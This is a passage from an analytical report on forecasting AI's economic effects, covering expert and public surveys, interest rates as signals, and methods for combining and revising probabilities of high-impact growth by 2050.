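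A fall in employment in exposed occupations is harder to confuse with a recession, provided the forecaster compares it with employment elsewhere. Recessions usually hit construction and manufacturing hard, whereas in the substantial scenario employment falls 3.9 percent in cognitive jobs and rises 4.6 percent in the rest. A hiring slump hurts mainly newcomers, so if the gap between exposed and other occupations spread to workers in their thirties and forties, that would be a much stronger sign of AI than a wider gap among 22-year-olds. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure every month.

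Real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if AI makes investment more profitable or people expect to be much richer. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the net return to capital rises from 6.5 percent to 7.0 percent by 2030 in the substantial scenario and to 8.3 percent in the extreme one. Ordinary swings in bond markets could easily hide a rise of half a percentage point, so only a rise close to the extreme scenario's would stand out. Government borrowing and the building boom can also push rates up, so false alarms are likely. Yields on bonds that mature in 20 or 30 years are less sensitive to the current boom than short-term rates are.

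The robot figures come from the earlier example, in which 10 million robots at the end of 2045, doubling every two years, bring growth close to or above 5 percent by 2050. Working backwards gives about 55,000 robots at the end of 2030, 310,000 at the end of 2035 and 1.8 million at the end of 2040. The count should exclude ordinary factory robots, because orders for them rise and fall with manufacturers' investment budgets, and a good year for car makers could look like a breakthrough. A count of robots that care for patients or repair houses is much less likely to give a false alarm. A low count in 2030 would be strong evidence against a robot-driven boom before 2040, but robot numbers could still catch up by 2050 if they doubled faster.

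## Using the forecasts of experts and financial markets

We cannot yet tell from the economic data of 2026 whether AI is having a modest effect or starting to have a large one, so it helps to know what informed people expect. Economists, AI researchers and superforecasters have given their forecasts in surveys, and investors reveal theirs indirectly through the interest rates they accept. Most expect economic growth to stay near its past rate. How much weight these forecasts deserve depends on whether the people making them would foresee a sharp change in growth.

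### A survey of economists and AI experts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed survey so far. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the survey. They forecast how the US economy would develop, and then how it would develop under three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030.

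| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
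| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

A capability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone had used it that way. Superforecasters were slightly more cautious than economists, assigning a 45 percent probability to the slow scenario and 13 percent to the rapid one.

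The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid | 80% interval, 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

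The economists' median forecast for growth in 2045–49 under the rapid scenario is 3.5 percent, the figure given in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which shares the paper's title, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The paper's abstract gives "around 4%" because it describes experts in general, and the other expert groups gave higher figures.

Even 2.5 percent is optimistic compared with official and private forecasts. Of nine such forecasts for 2025–29, eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the two available for the late 2040s were 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Still, without the rapid scenario, none of the medians comes near severe change. These are forecasts of total GDP, so if the population grows 0.3 percent a year, the high-impact threshold of 5 percent growth per person requires GDP growth of 5.3 percent. The median AI expert expects that rate for 2045–49 after rapid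 progress.

Karger and colleagues did not ask for the probability of passing that mark, but the survey answers allow a rough estimate. The economists' pooled forecasts for 2045–49 have a standard deviation of 2.17 percentage points. On a bell curve with that spread, centred on their median of 2.5 percent, the probability of growth above 5.3 percent is about 10 percent. Superforecasters have the same median, so their figure would be similar. If AI experts' forecasts have the same spread around 3.0 percent, their figure would be about 14 percent. These estimates exclude any boom that begins and ends between 2030 and 2044, because the survey didn't cover those years.

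In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of people aged 16 and over who have or want a job to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They expect it to fall to 59 percent in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing, so AI accounts for about four points of the fall, or some 11 million people. That is well short of the employment mark. But the pooled forecasts also give about a 14 percent chance that the share falls below 45 percent in the rapid scenario, and a fall that large very probably would reach the mark. The median economist also expects labour's share of income to drop from 55 to 45 percent in the rapid scenario.

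### Why rapid progress adds so little growth

The rapid scenario describes AI and robots that can do most work as cheaply as people by 2030. In most growth models, that would produce growth far above 3.5 percent. In their written explanations, economists most often mention slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mention an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Several doubt that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has.

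Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect by 2029, but not by the late 2040s, when firms would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt AI that was already cheap and reliable. Electric motors went from 5 to 50 percent of factory power in about 20 years, and that was one of the slowest cases. So economists who expect 3.5 percent must have other reasons. They may think people will remain essential to much of the work, or that the boom will be over by 2045. Some probably didn't accept the scenario as written. Judging by the explanations, people who departed from it usually assumed slower progress in robotics, which would lower growth a lot.

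Respondents with the highest growth forecasts said they expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the obstacles, and some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham, an economist who now works at METR, concluded from published forecasts in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

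- 78.7 percent is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
- 16.1 percent is disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario.
- 4.9 percent is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
- 0.3 percent is disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen.

Disagreement about economics therefore matters about 50 times as much as disagreement about AI. The result for 2045–49 is almost the same.

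This is partly arithmetic, though. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference changes expected growth by 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant 15 percent growth, the same difference would change expected growth by about 1.7 points. Economists who think AI's capabilities matter little for growth can therefore disagree widely about those capabilities with little effect on their growth forecasts. Cunningham's comparison included models in which AI raises growth to 18 or 30 percent a year, where beliefs about capabilities matter far more, so both findings can be right.

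Two people may also imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, and the calculation counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small. In any case, a forecaster who wants to learn from other experts should mostly ask them what would happen *if* capable AI arrived.

### Published forecasts and AI company leaders

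Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates from banks, international organisations and academics, ten of which are shown in the table. Cunningham records the two largest as 18 and 30 percentage points of extra growth, but those are total growth rates, so normal growth must be subtracted from them.

| Forecast | Percentage points AI adds to yearly growth |
|---|---|
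| Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 |
| International Monetary Fund, for Europe | 0.2 |
| OECD, for the countries most exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 |
| Bank for International Settlements | 2.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, most optimistic case | 2.8 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | about 16 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, default settings | about 27 |

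Only the last two estimates are large enough to raise US growth per person above 5 percent. The ten estimates are not independent, however. Penn Wharton and the IMF both use Acemoglu's method and his estimate that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. The Bank for International Settlements took its main assumption from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Most of the estimates cover only five or ten years and leave out robots, so they are more useful for 2035 than for 2050.

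The largest figures aren't really forecasts. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, said he did not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, and that his own timeline was longer. Korinek and Suh show what would follow from full automation within 20 years but don't estimate how likely it is.

Leaders of AI companies do make forecasts in this range. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and in 2025 he suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. His colleague Jack Clark argued in October 2026 that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, about a third more than without AI, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The figure comes from the company's extreme scenario, and Clark called the prospect outlandish and said it depended on "singularity-like conditions".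 EconoTimes also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five respondents in every group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030.

Ben Moll, who is betting against explosive growth, thinks it would happen only if five conditions were all met. One, according to Fortune, is that automation spreads through the economy far faster than it has before.

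### What the public expects

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults. The typical answers imply that by 2030 GDP will be 10 percent higher than it would be without AI and unemployment will be around 5 percent. About a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

Anthropic calculated the GDP figure by putting answers from that survey into its economic model. Respondents estimated what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much it would do alone, how productive it would make people and how long finding a new job would take, but none of them forecast GDP. A gain of 10 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 means growth of about 4.8 percent a year, while members of the public who estimated growth directly for Karger and colleagues gave a median forecast of 2.4 percent.

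The two surveys took place months apart and cover slightly different periods, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Members of the public seem to forecast near-normal growth when shown a chart of past growth, and much faster growth when researchers use a model to calculate what their views on AI imply. The same could be true of experts. Neither method is clearly better, because the model leaves out obstacles that people may consider when they forecast growth directly.

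### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a joint statement on AI organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. Within days, the statement had almost 2,000 signatories.

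The 2,000 people who signed the statement did not necessarily forecast severe change, because "may" and "could" suit someone who puts the chance at 2 percent as well as someone who puts it at 60. Acemoglu signed, although he had estimated a total gain of less than 1 percent over ten years. So did Jason Furman, who finds little sign of AI in the productivity data so far. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad agreement to tight and vague wording. The best-known critic, John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, also accepted that AI "might have big effects" and objected mainly to governments acting before they understand those effects.

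The statement shows that many leading economists no longer consider such a transformation too far-fetched to discuss. They still disagree about its direction. When the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about jobs a month earlier, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

### Interest rates as a forecast

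Investors have money at stake, which survey respondents don't. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their expectations should show up in real interest rates. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If people save less, borrowers have to pay more. In the simplest model,

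r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. The impatience rate ρ measures how much people prefer spending now, and it includes the yearly risk of death. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years in return for interest. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 3 percent would also raise the rate by about 3 points, so one cannot tell from high rates alone whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

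There is some evidence for both effects. Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional growth forecasts across many countries and found that when expected growth rises by one percentage point, real rates rise by about half a percentage point. For the effect of mortality risk, they cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

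Real interest rates have risen in 2026. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from 1.72 percent on 27 February (ConvexTrade, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026) to 2.92 percent by 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%*, 2026). This is well above the long-term average of 0.99 percent (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026) but below the record of 4.41 percent (Trading Economics, *United States 10 Year TIPS Yield*, 2026). That record dates from around 2000, and a decade of slow growth followed, so high rates can also reflect misplaced optimism.

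### What current rates imply

If investors were sure of explosive growth within a few years, interest rates would be many times higher. But if they thought it much less likely, rates would barely rise. People value an extra dollar most in futures where they are poorer, so the possibility of ordinary growth sustains demand for bonds.

Suppose a bond pays one dollar in T years, and there is a probability *p* that an explosion or extinction makes that dollar almost worthless to its owner. The bond is then worth only 1 − *p* times as much today, and its yearly yield rises by

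−ln(1 − *p*)/T

| Chance of explosion or extinction before the bond matures | Added to ten-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are upper limits, since a dollar would still be worth something in most booms. The rise of 1.2 percentage points in the ten-year yield since February would fit an increase in this probability from zero to about 11 percent if nothing else had changed, but other things did. Furman finds that the data-centre boom itself raises interest rates, and government borrowing and inflation risk can also raise them.

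A high-impact outcome is even harder to detect in interest rates than an explosion. With σ at 1, a 30 percent chance of one decade of 5 percent growth would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the 30-year yield. That yield moved between 2.43 and 2.78 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to ConvexTrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). Current rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of an early explosion, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance of a high-impact outcome by 2050 at 10 percent or 30 percent.

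Chow and colleagues discuss further objections. If AI brings valuable new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want money in the future as much as they do now. If people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. In both cases, interest rates would still rise if investors expected extinction. If households are short-sighted, rates can still respond, as long as professional investors see the change coming.

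The statistical link is also weak. Changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates in the paper's data. A planned test of whether growth expectations *cause* higher rates, using announcements of new patents, was still in progress in the 2023 draft.

### Why share prices are harder to read

Share prices are an even less reliable guide to transformative AI than interest rates. Pete Klenow of Stanford cited them when the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of leading economists whether AI would substantially raise income growth within ten years, answering, "The stock market seems to think so." But the firm that profits from transformative AI may not be on the stock market yet, or a government may take the profits. Extinction would make all shares worthless, so the risk of it lowers prices and can offset the expectation of a boom.

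Faster growth can lower share prices. A share is worth its future profits, discounted at the interest rate r. If profits grow at rate g forever, the price is proportional to 1/(r − g). With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 0.5, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 5 percent, so r − g is 3 points. Growth of 5 percent gives a rate of 11 percent, so r − g is 6 points and the price halves relative to current profits. If σ is above 1, prices rise instead, and economists disagree about whether it is. High prices for AI shares show that investors expect those companies to make large profits, which is compatible with a moderate effect on the whole economy.

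### How much weight each group deserves

Every group has tended to underestimate AI progress, outsiders more than insiders. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The same pattern may already be appearing in the 2026 survey, in which economists expected generative AI to assist with about 10 percent of work hours in 2030, up from a 2024 estimate of 3.4 percent. By early 2026 the figure was 5.2 percent, and at that pace it would pass 10 percent in 2028.

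Economists know more than the other groups about bottlenecks, investment and past technologies, but their record of forecasting economic growth is hard to judge. Anyone who predicted 2 percent growth every year since 1870 would have looked like an excellent long-range forecaster, even with no ability to foresee a break from that trend. Superforecasters are similarly hard to judge, since most earned the title on geopolitical questions with much shorter deadlines. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues think may have pulled answers towards the trend.

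Incentives distort the forecasts in both directions. AI company leaders need investors to believe in enormous growth, while economists risk little by being wrong along with the rest of their profession. The survey awarded prizes for well-argued explanations because nobody could yet score the forecasts' accuracy.

Selection can also bias expert forecasts. Of the 4,866 experts invited, only 147 finished the survey, and only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known names. People who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to choose to work at an AI company. The public's forecasts deserve little weight because they seem to depend so much on the question.

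It is sensible to rely on people close to the technology to forecast what AI will be able to do, after a discount for their incentives, and to give economists more weight on its economic effects. Suppose progress in 2026 justifies doubling the chance of the rapid scenario from 14 to 28 percent. Economists' forecasts imply about a 25 percent chance of passing the high-impact growth mark in 2045–49 if that scenario happens, so their overall forecast would rise only from 10 to 12 percent. AI experts' forecasts imply about a 50 percent chance, so their overall forecast would rise from 14 to 20 percent, assuming they also initially gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Weighting economists at 60 percent and AI experts at 40 percent gives a combined forecast of about 15 percent.

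That is at the top of the 10 to 15 percent range from the historical record. But most of the respondents started from the same history of steady growth, so a forecaster who has already used that history should treat their answers as only weak new evidence.

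## Combining the evidence into a probability and revising it

The forecasts of economists and AI experts combine to about a 15 percent chance of fast growth in the late 2040s. That figure doesn't show how much comes from beliefs about AI and how much from beliefs about the economy. To separate the two, a forecaster can divide the future into a few paths for AI's capabilities, put a probability on each path, and estimate the chance of a high-impact outcome if that path comes true. The overall probability is

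P(high impact) = Σ P(path) × P(high impact, given that path)

The paths must not overlap, and they must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

### Two invented forecasters

The cautious and bold forecasters in this table are fictional. Both use the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios from the survey by Karger and colleagues. In the rapid scenario, AI and robots can do most work as cheaply as people by the end of 2030.

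| Path | Cautious: path | Cautious: high impact on it | Cautious: product | Bold: path | Bold: high impact on it | Bold: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2% | 0.8% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 6% | 2.8% | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Rapid | 14% | 25% | 3.5% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Total | 100% | | 7% | 100% | | 41% |

The cautious forecaster uses the surveyed economists' average probability for each path. The 25 percent is roughly what those economists' growth forecasts imply for the late 2040s after rapid progress. The bold forecaster thinks cheap robots would remove most of the weak links.

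An outcome counts as high-impact if it includes fast growth, a large fall in employment, or both. To find the probability of such an outcome on each path, a forecaster adds the chances of the two changes and subtracts the chance of both, so that no future is counted twice. On the rapid path, the bold forecaster might give fast growth a 60 percent chance, the fall in employment 40 percent, and both together 30 percent. The chance of a high-impact outcome on that path is then 60 + 40 − 30, or 70 percent.

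Swapping the two forecasters' inputs shows what each disagreement contributes.

| | Cautious view of AI's path | Bold view of AI's path |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious view of the economics | 7% | 15% |
| Bold view of the economics | 18% | 41% |

Changing only the cautious forecaster's view of AI progress raises their probability by 8 percentage points, and changing only their view of the economics raises it by 11. Changing both raises it by 34, because rapid progress matters much more to someone who thinks it would transform the economy. If the two forecasters could discuss only one subject, economics would be a slightly better choice.

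Real groups differ less about AI's path than these two do. The survey's probabilities for the slow scenario range only from 38 percent among AI experts to 45 percent among superforecasters (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* split the question in the same way in interviews with experts, and found less disagreement than expected about how human-level AI would affect the economy. Benjamin Jones, an economist who had called Tom Davidson's figure of 30 percent growth implausible, accepted that robots equal to people physically and mentally could produce "really rapid growth".

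That seems to conflict with the 3.5 percent growth that the surveyed economists expected after rapid progress, but they may have pictured less capable machines. Davidson's model needs robots that can fix a leaking toilet and look after toddlers. A forecaster who takes the path probabilities from one source and the chances of severe change from another should check that both sources describe the same kind of AI.

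### A check by another route

The earlier estimates of capability and delay give a second calculation that uses different paths. They put the chance that AI can do month-long office projects early enough to affect growth by 2050 at about 66 percent, of which about 23 points involve fast adoption. Suppose there is an even chance that AI then takes over half of all human work, and a one-in-three chance that capital keeps pace with output if it does. With enough capital, growth passes 5 percent a year at any speed of adoption. Without it, growth passes 5 percent only if adoption is fast. The probability is therefore

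0.5 × (⅓ × 66 + ⅔ × 23) = 19 percent

The even chance and the one-in-three chance are judgements, and each strongly affects the result. If AI had only a 30 percent chance of taking over half of human work, the result would be 11 percent. The calculation also leaves out capable robots and lasting job losses, either of which could produce a high-impact outcome by itself. On the other hand, it assumes that displaced workers move to other jobs, though many might not manage to. The result falls between the two fictional forecasters' totals, which is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because all three calculations rest on judgement.

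### The five conditions of Moll and Imas

In a September 2026 essay, Moll and Imas accept that growth theory sets no upper limit on growth. A slightly extended version of the undergraduate growth model can produce explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Some people at AI companies expect this soon. Moll and Imas quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which would mean growth of 100 percent a year.

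They object that models of this kind rest on five unstated assumptions, all of which would have to hold in the real economy. The table lists these assumptions with an example of how each could fail. The probabilities in the last column are invented, and each one applies only if the assumptions above it hold.

| Condition | One way it could fail | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | Firms reorganise slowly, or robots come late | 50% |
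| People keep spending heavily on what machines make | Spending shifts to human care or scarce land | 70% |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | People who lose their wages stop buying | 80% |
| AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value | An attack shuts down banks or power grids | 90% |
| AI automates research, and technology grows explosively | Slow experiments hold researchers back | 80% |

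The second condition covers what economists call relational goods, for which the person providing the service is part of what the customer pays for. Understanding AI gives the example of coffee shops, which still employ baristas although machines make excellent coffee. If machine-made goods are 40 percent of spending and grow 30 percent a year while everything else grows 1 percent, the economy grows 12.6 percent a year. If the machine-made share falls to 20 percent because those goods get so cheap, growth drops to 6.8 percent, even though machine-made goods still grow 30 percent a year.

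If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). With the probabilities in the table, the answer is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.20, or 20 percent

The later probabilities are higher because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. AI that had already automated most of the economy would very likely be able to do research too, so the last condition is much more likely in that world than it is today. A forecaster who estimates the five probabilities separately and multiplies them will miss this and get a result that is too low.

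Multiplying the probabilities is sound if every condition is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. It is easy to include a condition that isn't necessary. In the capital-only model, growth reaches 15 percent without any new technology if each robot produces output worth its full cost every year, so explosive progress in research may not be necessary. If double-digit growth still occurred in half the cases where only the research condition failed, the overall probability would rise from 20 to 23 percent.

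A longer list of steps can also lower the estimate. Dividing "fast automation" into ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance, would give it a probability of 35 percent, even though each step looks almost certain. Sceptics can make the same mistake, as Freddie deBoer did with the 17 conditions of his bet.

Someone could agree with all of Moll and Imas's essay and still think severe change by 2050 fairly likely. Moll and Imas say they are not making a forecast. They limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years, which end between 2036 and 2041, and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. The claim is about growth above 10 percent, twice the 5 percent mark for a high-impact outcome, and their own baseline is 4 to 5 percent. If growth followed a bell curve centered on 4.5 percent, with the same spread as the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s, the chance of passing the 5 percent mark would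 be about 36 percent after allowing for population growth.

The conditions for 5 percent growth are also less strict. The last condition is unnecessary, because the substantial scenario, continued to 2035, reaches about 8 percent a year without an explosion in technology. The others are easier to meet because automation has to cover much less of the economy.

### Averaging over rival models

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth range from 0.1 to 30 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

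Two of the models in this report produce very different growth rates. In the baseline of Jones and Tonetti, weak links keep growth just above 2 percent for decades. In GATE, Epoch AI's simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, as Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* explains. Even GATE's developers were surprised by how early growth accelerated. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

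A forecaster who can't tell which model is closer to the truth should average the *probabilities* they imply, weighted by how much each model deserves to be trusted. Suppose the weak-links model gets a weight of 80 percent and implies a 4 percent chance of a high-impact outcome, while the explosive model gets 20 percent and implies an 80 percent chance. The average is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 80 = 19 percent

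Averaging the growth rates instead would be a mistake. With growth of 2.2 percent in one model and 20 percent in the other, the weighted average is 5.8 percent. That is above the 5 percent mark, so severe change would look like the expected result even though the forecaster gives it only about one chance in five. Averaging the size of the economy is even more misleading. After 15 years, the economy would be 1.4 times as large in the first model and 15.4 times as large in the second. The weighted average is 4.2 times, which is not close to the result in either model.

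The forecast depends largely on the weight given to the explosive model. Halving that weight to 10 percent lowers the forecast from 19 to 12 percent, and raising it to 30 percent raises the forecast to 27 percent. A forecaster should publish that range along with the central figure, and should also repeat the calculation without each model in turn to check whether the result depends on a single model, however many others are in the average.

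Models that share a method or a key assumption should split a single weight. Otherwise, Acemoglu's estimate and the two that borrow his figure for profitable automation would count as three independent estimates, though they rest largely on one argument.

In the example, the explosive model implies 80 percent rather than 100 because no model should be trusted completely, even within its own calculation. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy warned that a model's simplifications become riskier the further one takes it from the setting it was built to explain. An economy run by robots is very far from any such setting. Furman makes a similar point about a much more ordinary question, the effect of the data-centre boom on GDP. He calls the Federal Reserve's model "just one model" and recommends using several approaches.

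People's forecasts can be averaged in more than one way. The simple average of the two fictional totals, 7 and 41 percent, is 24 percent. Averaging the forecasters' inputs first and then multiplying gives 20 percent. The simple average is the right choice if one forecaster is correct and nobody knows which. Averaging the inputs makes more sense if each forecaster is probably partly right about both AI and the economy.

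### What a median hides

Two forecasters can have nearly the same median for growth but disagree widely about the chance of severe change. Suppose one is sure that growth in the late 2040s will be close to 2.5 percent, while the other gives that outcome an 80 percent chance and gives 8 percent growth a 20 percent chance. Their medians are about 2.5 and 2.7 percent, but the first sees almost no chance that growth will pass the 5 percent mark and the second sees a one in five chance. The overall median of 2.5 percent in the survey by Karger and colleagues therefore can't show by itself how likely severe change is. A survey has to ask forecasters for that probability, or at least for a range of growth rates.

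Median dates cause the same confusion, because an event can have a substantial chance of happening years before its median date. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil's median date for US growth above 5 percent was between 2055 and 2060. If the median were in the middle of that range and the chance were the same every year from 2025, the probability by the end of 2050 would be about 42 percent. If his estimates instead formed a bell curve around that median with a standard deviation of ten years, it would be about 26 percent. Erdil was the more cautious of the two researchers in the discussion, and Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* describes their dates for important milestones as differing by factors of two or three.

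### Revising the forecast

Bayes' rule is the standard way to change a probability when new evidence arrives. It is the calculation already applied to the quiet data of 2026:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A surprising observation can change a forecast much more than those data did. Suppose US labour productivity grows by more than 4 percent a year from 2028 to 2030, which would surprise most economists. A forecaster might give this a 30 percent chance if the country is heading for a high-impact outcome by 2050, and a 3 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.03, or 10. If growth is lower, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.97, or 0.72.

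| | Before | After growth above 4% | After lower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 7% | 43% | 5% |
| Bold forecaster | 41% | 87% | 33% |

The cautious forecaster would raise the forecast a lot after the surprise and lower it only a little without it. The two revised forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the original 7 percent. If someone plans to raise a forecast on good news but not to lower it when the news fails to come, their current forecast is too low.

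The ratio depends as much on the 3 percent as on the 30. If a recovery from recession could also produce such growth, raising the chance of seeing it without severe change to 10 percent, the ratio would be only 3, and the cautious forecaster's probability would rise to 18 percent instead of 43. Writing down both numbers before the data arrive helps, because forecasters may later be tempted to choose numbers that protect their original opinion.

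Multiplying the ratios for related observations can also overstate the evidence. If productivity surged and labour's share of income fell sharply, a forecaster might assign ratios of 10 and 5 and multiply them to get 50, raising the cautious forecast to 79 percent. But a surge caused by automation makes a fall in labour's share much more likely. If the fall is only 1.5 times as probable on the high-impact path once the surge is known, the combined ratio is 15 and the forecast rises to 53 percent.

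News about AI's capabilities changes the overall forecast by changing the probability of each path. Suppose a new result is three times as probable on the rapid path as on the other two. The cautious forecaster's probability of the rapid path rises from 14 to 33 percent, but their overall forecast rises only from 7 to 11 percent. The bold forecaster's overall forecast rises from 41 to 56 percent. Evidence of better AI alone will therefore do little to raise the forecast of someone who doubts that better AI would change the economy much.

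### Why people who share evidence still disagree

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. Asterisk reports that the median superforecaster initially said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. The participants read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' had not changed. In a later study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

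Asterisk attributes the continued disagreement to the arguments being weak evidence. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, growth passes 20 percent under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others, and the model can't be used to determine which assumptions are right. Sensible people who start with very different estimates should therefore still have very different estimates after reading it.

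Weak evidence can even widen the gap. If both fictional forecasters accept an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, they move from 7 and 41 percent to 8 and 45 percent, and the gap between them grows from 34 to 37 percentage points. Starting from the tournament's final medians, the superforecasters would need a combined ratio of 39 to reach even odds, while the AI experts would need only 3. Evidence that strong will have to come mostly from the economy, because the arguments have been available to both sides for years.

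### Common errors and their signs

Some forecasts mistakenly treat AI as a one-off shock, calculating what today's AI could save and then assuming growth returns to normal. Forecasts with this flaw usually cover decades but rely on a fixed list of tasks or on savings from one old experiment. If today's AI would make the economy 12 percent richer, spreading that gain over 24 years adds about 0.5 percentage points to yearly growth. If better AI brought another gain of that size every five years, it would add 2.3 points. The opposite mistake is to assume that growth will stay at the rate seen in the best years of adoption forever.

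A forecast that goes from AI test scores to GDP without estimating how much work AI will do or when firms will use it omits most of the economics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society for this reason. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in capabilities has already begun, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution is an extraordinary achievement, but it will add almost nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make something.

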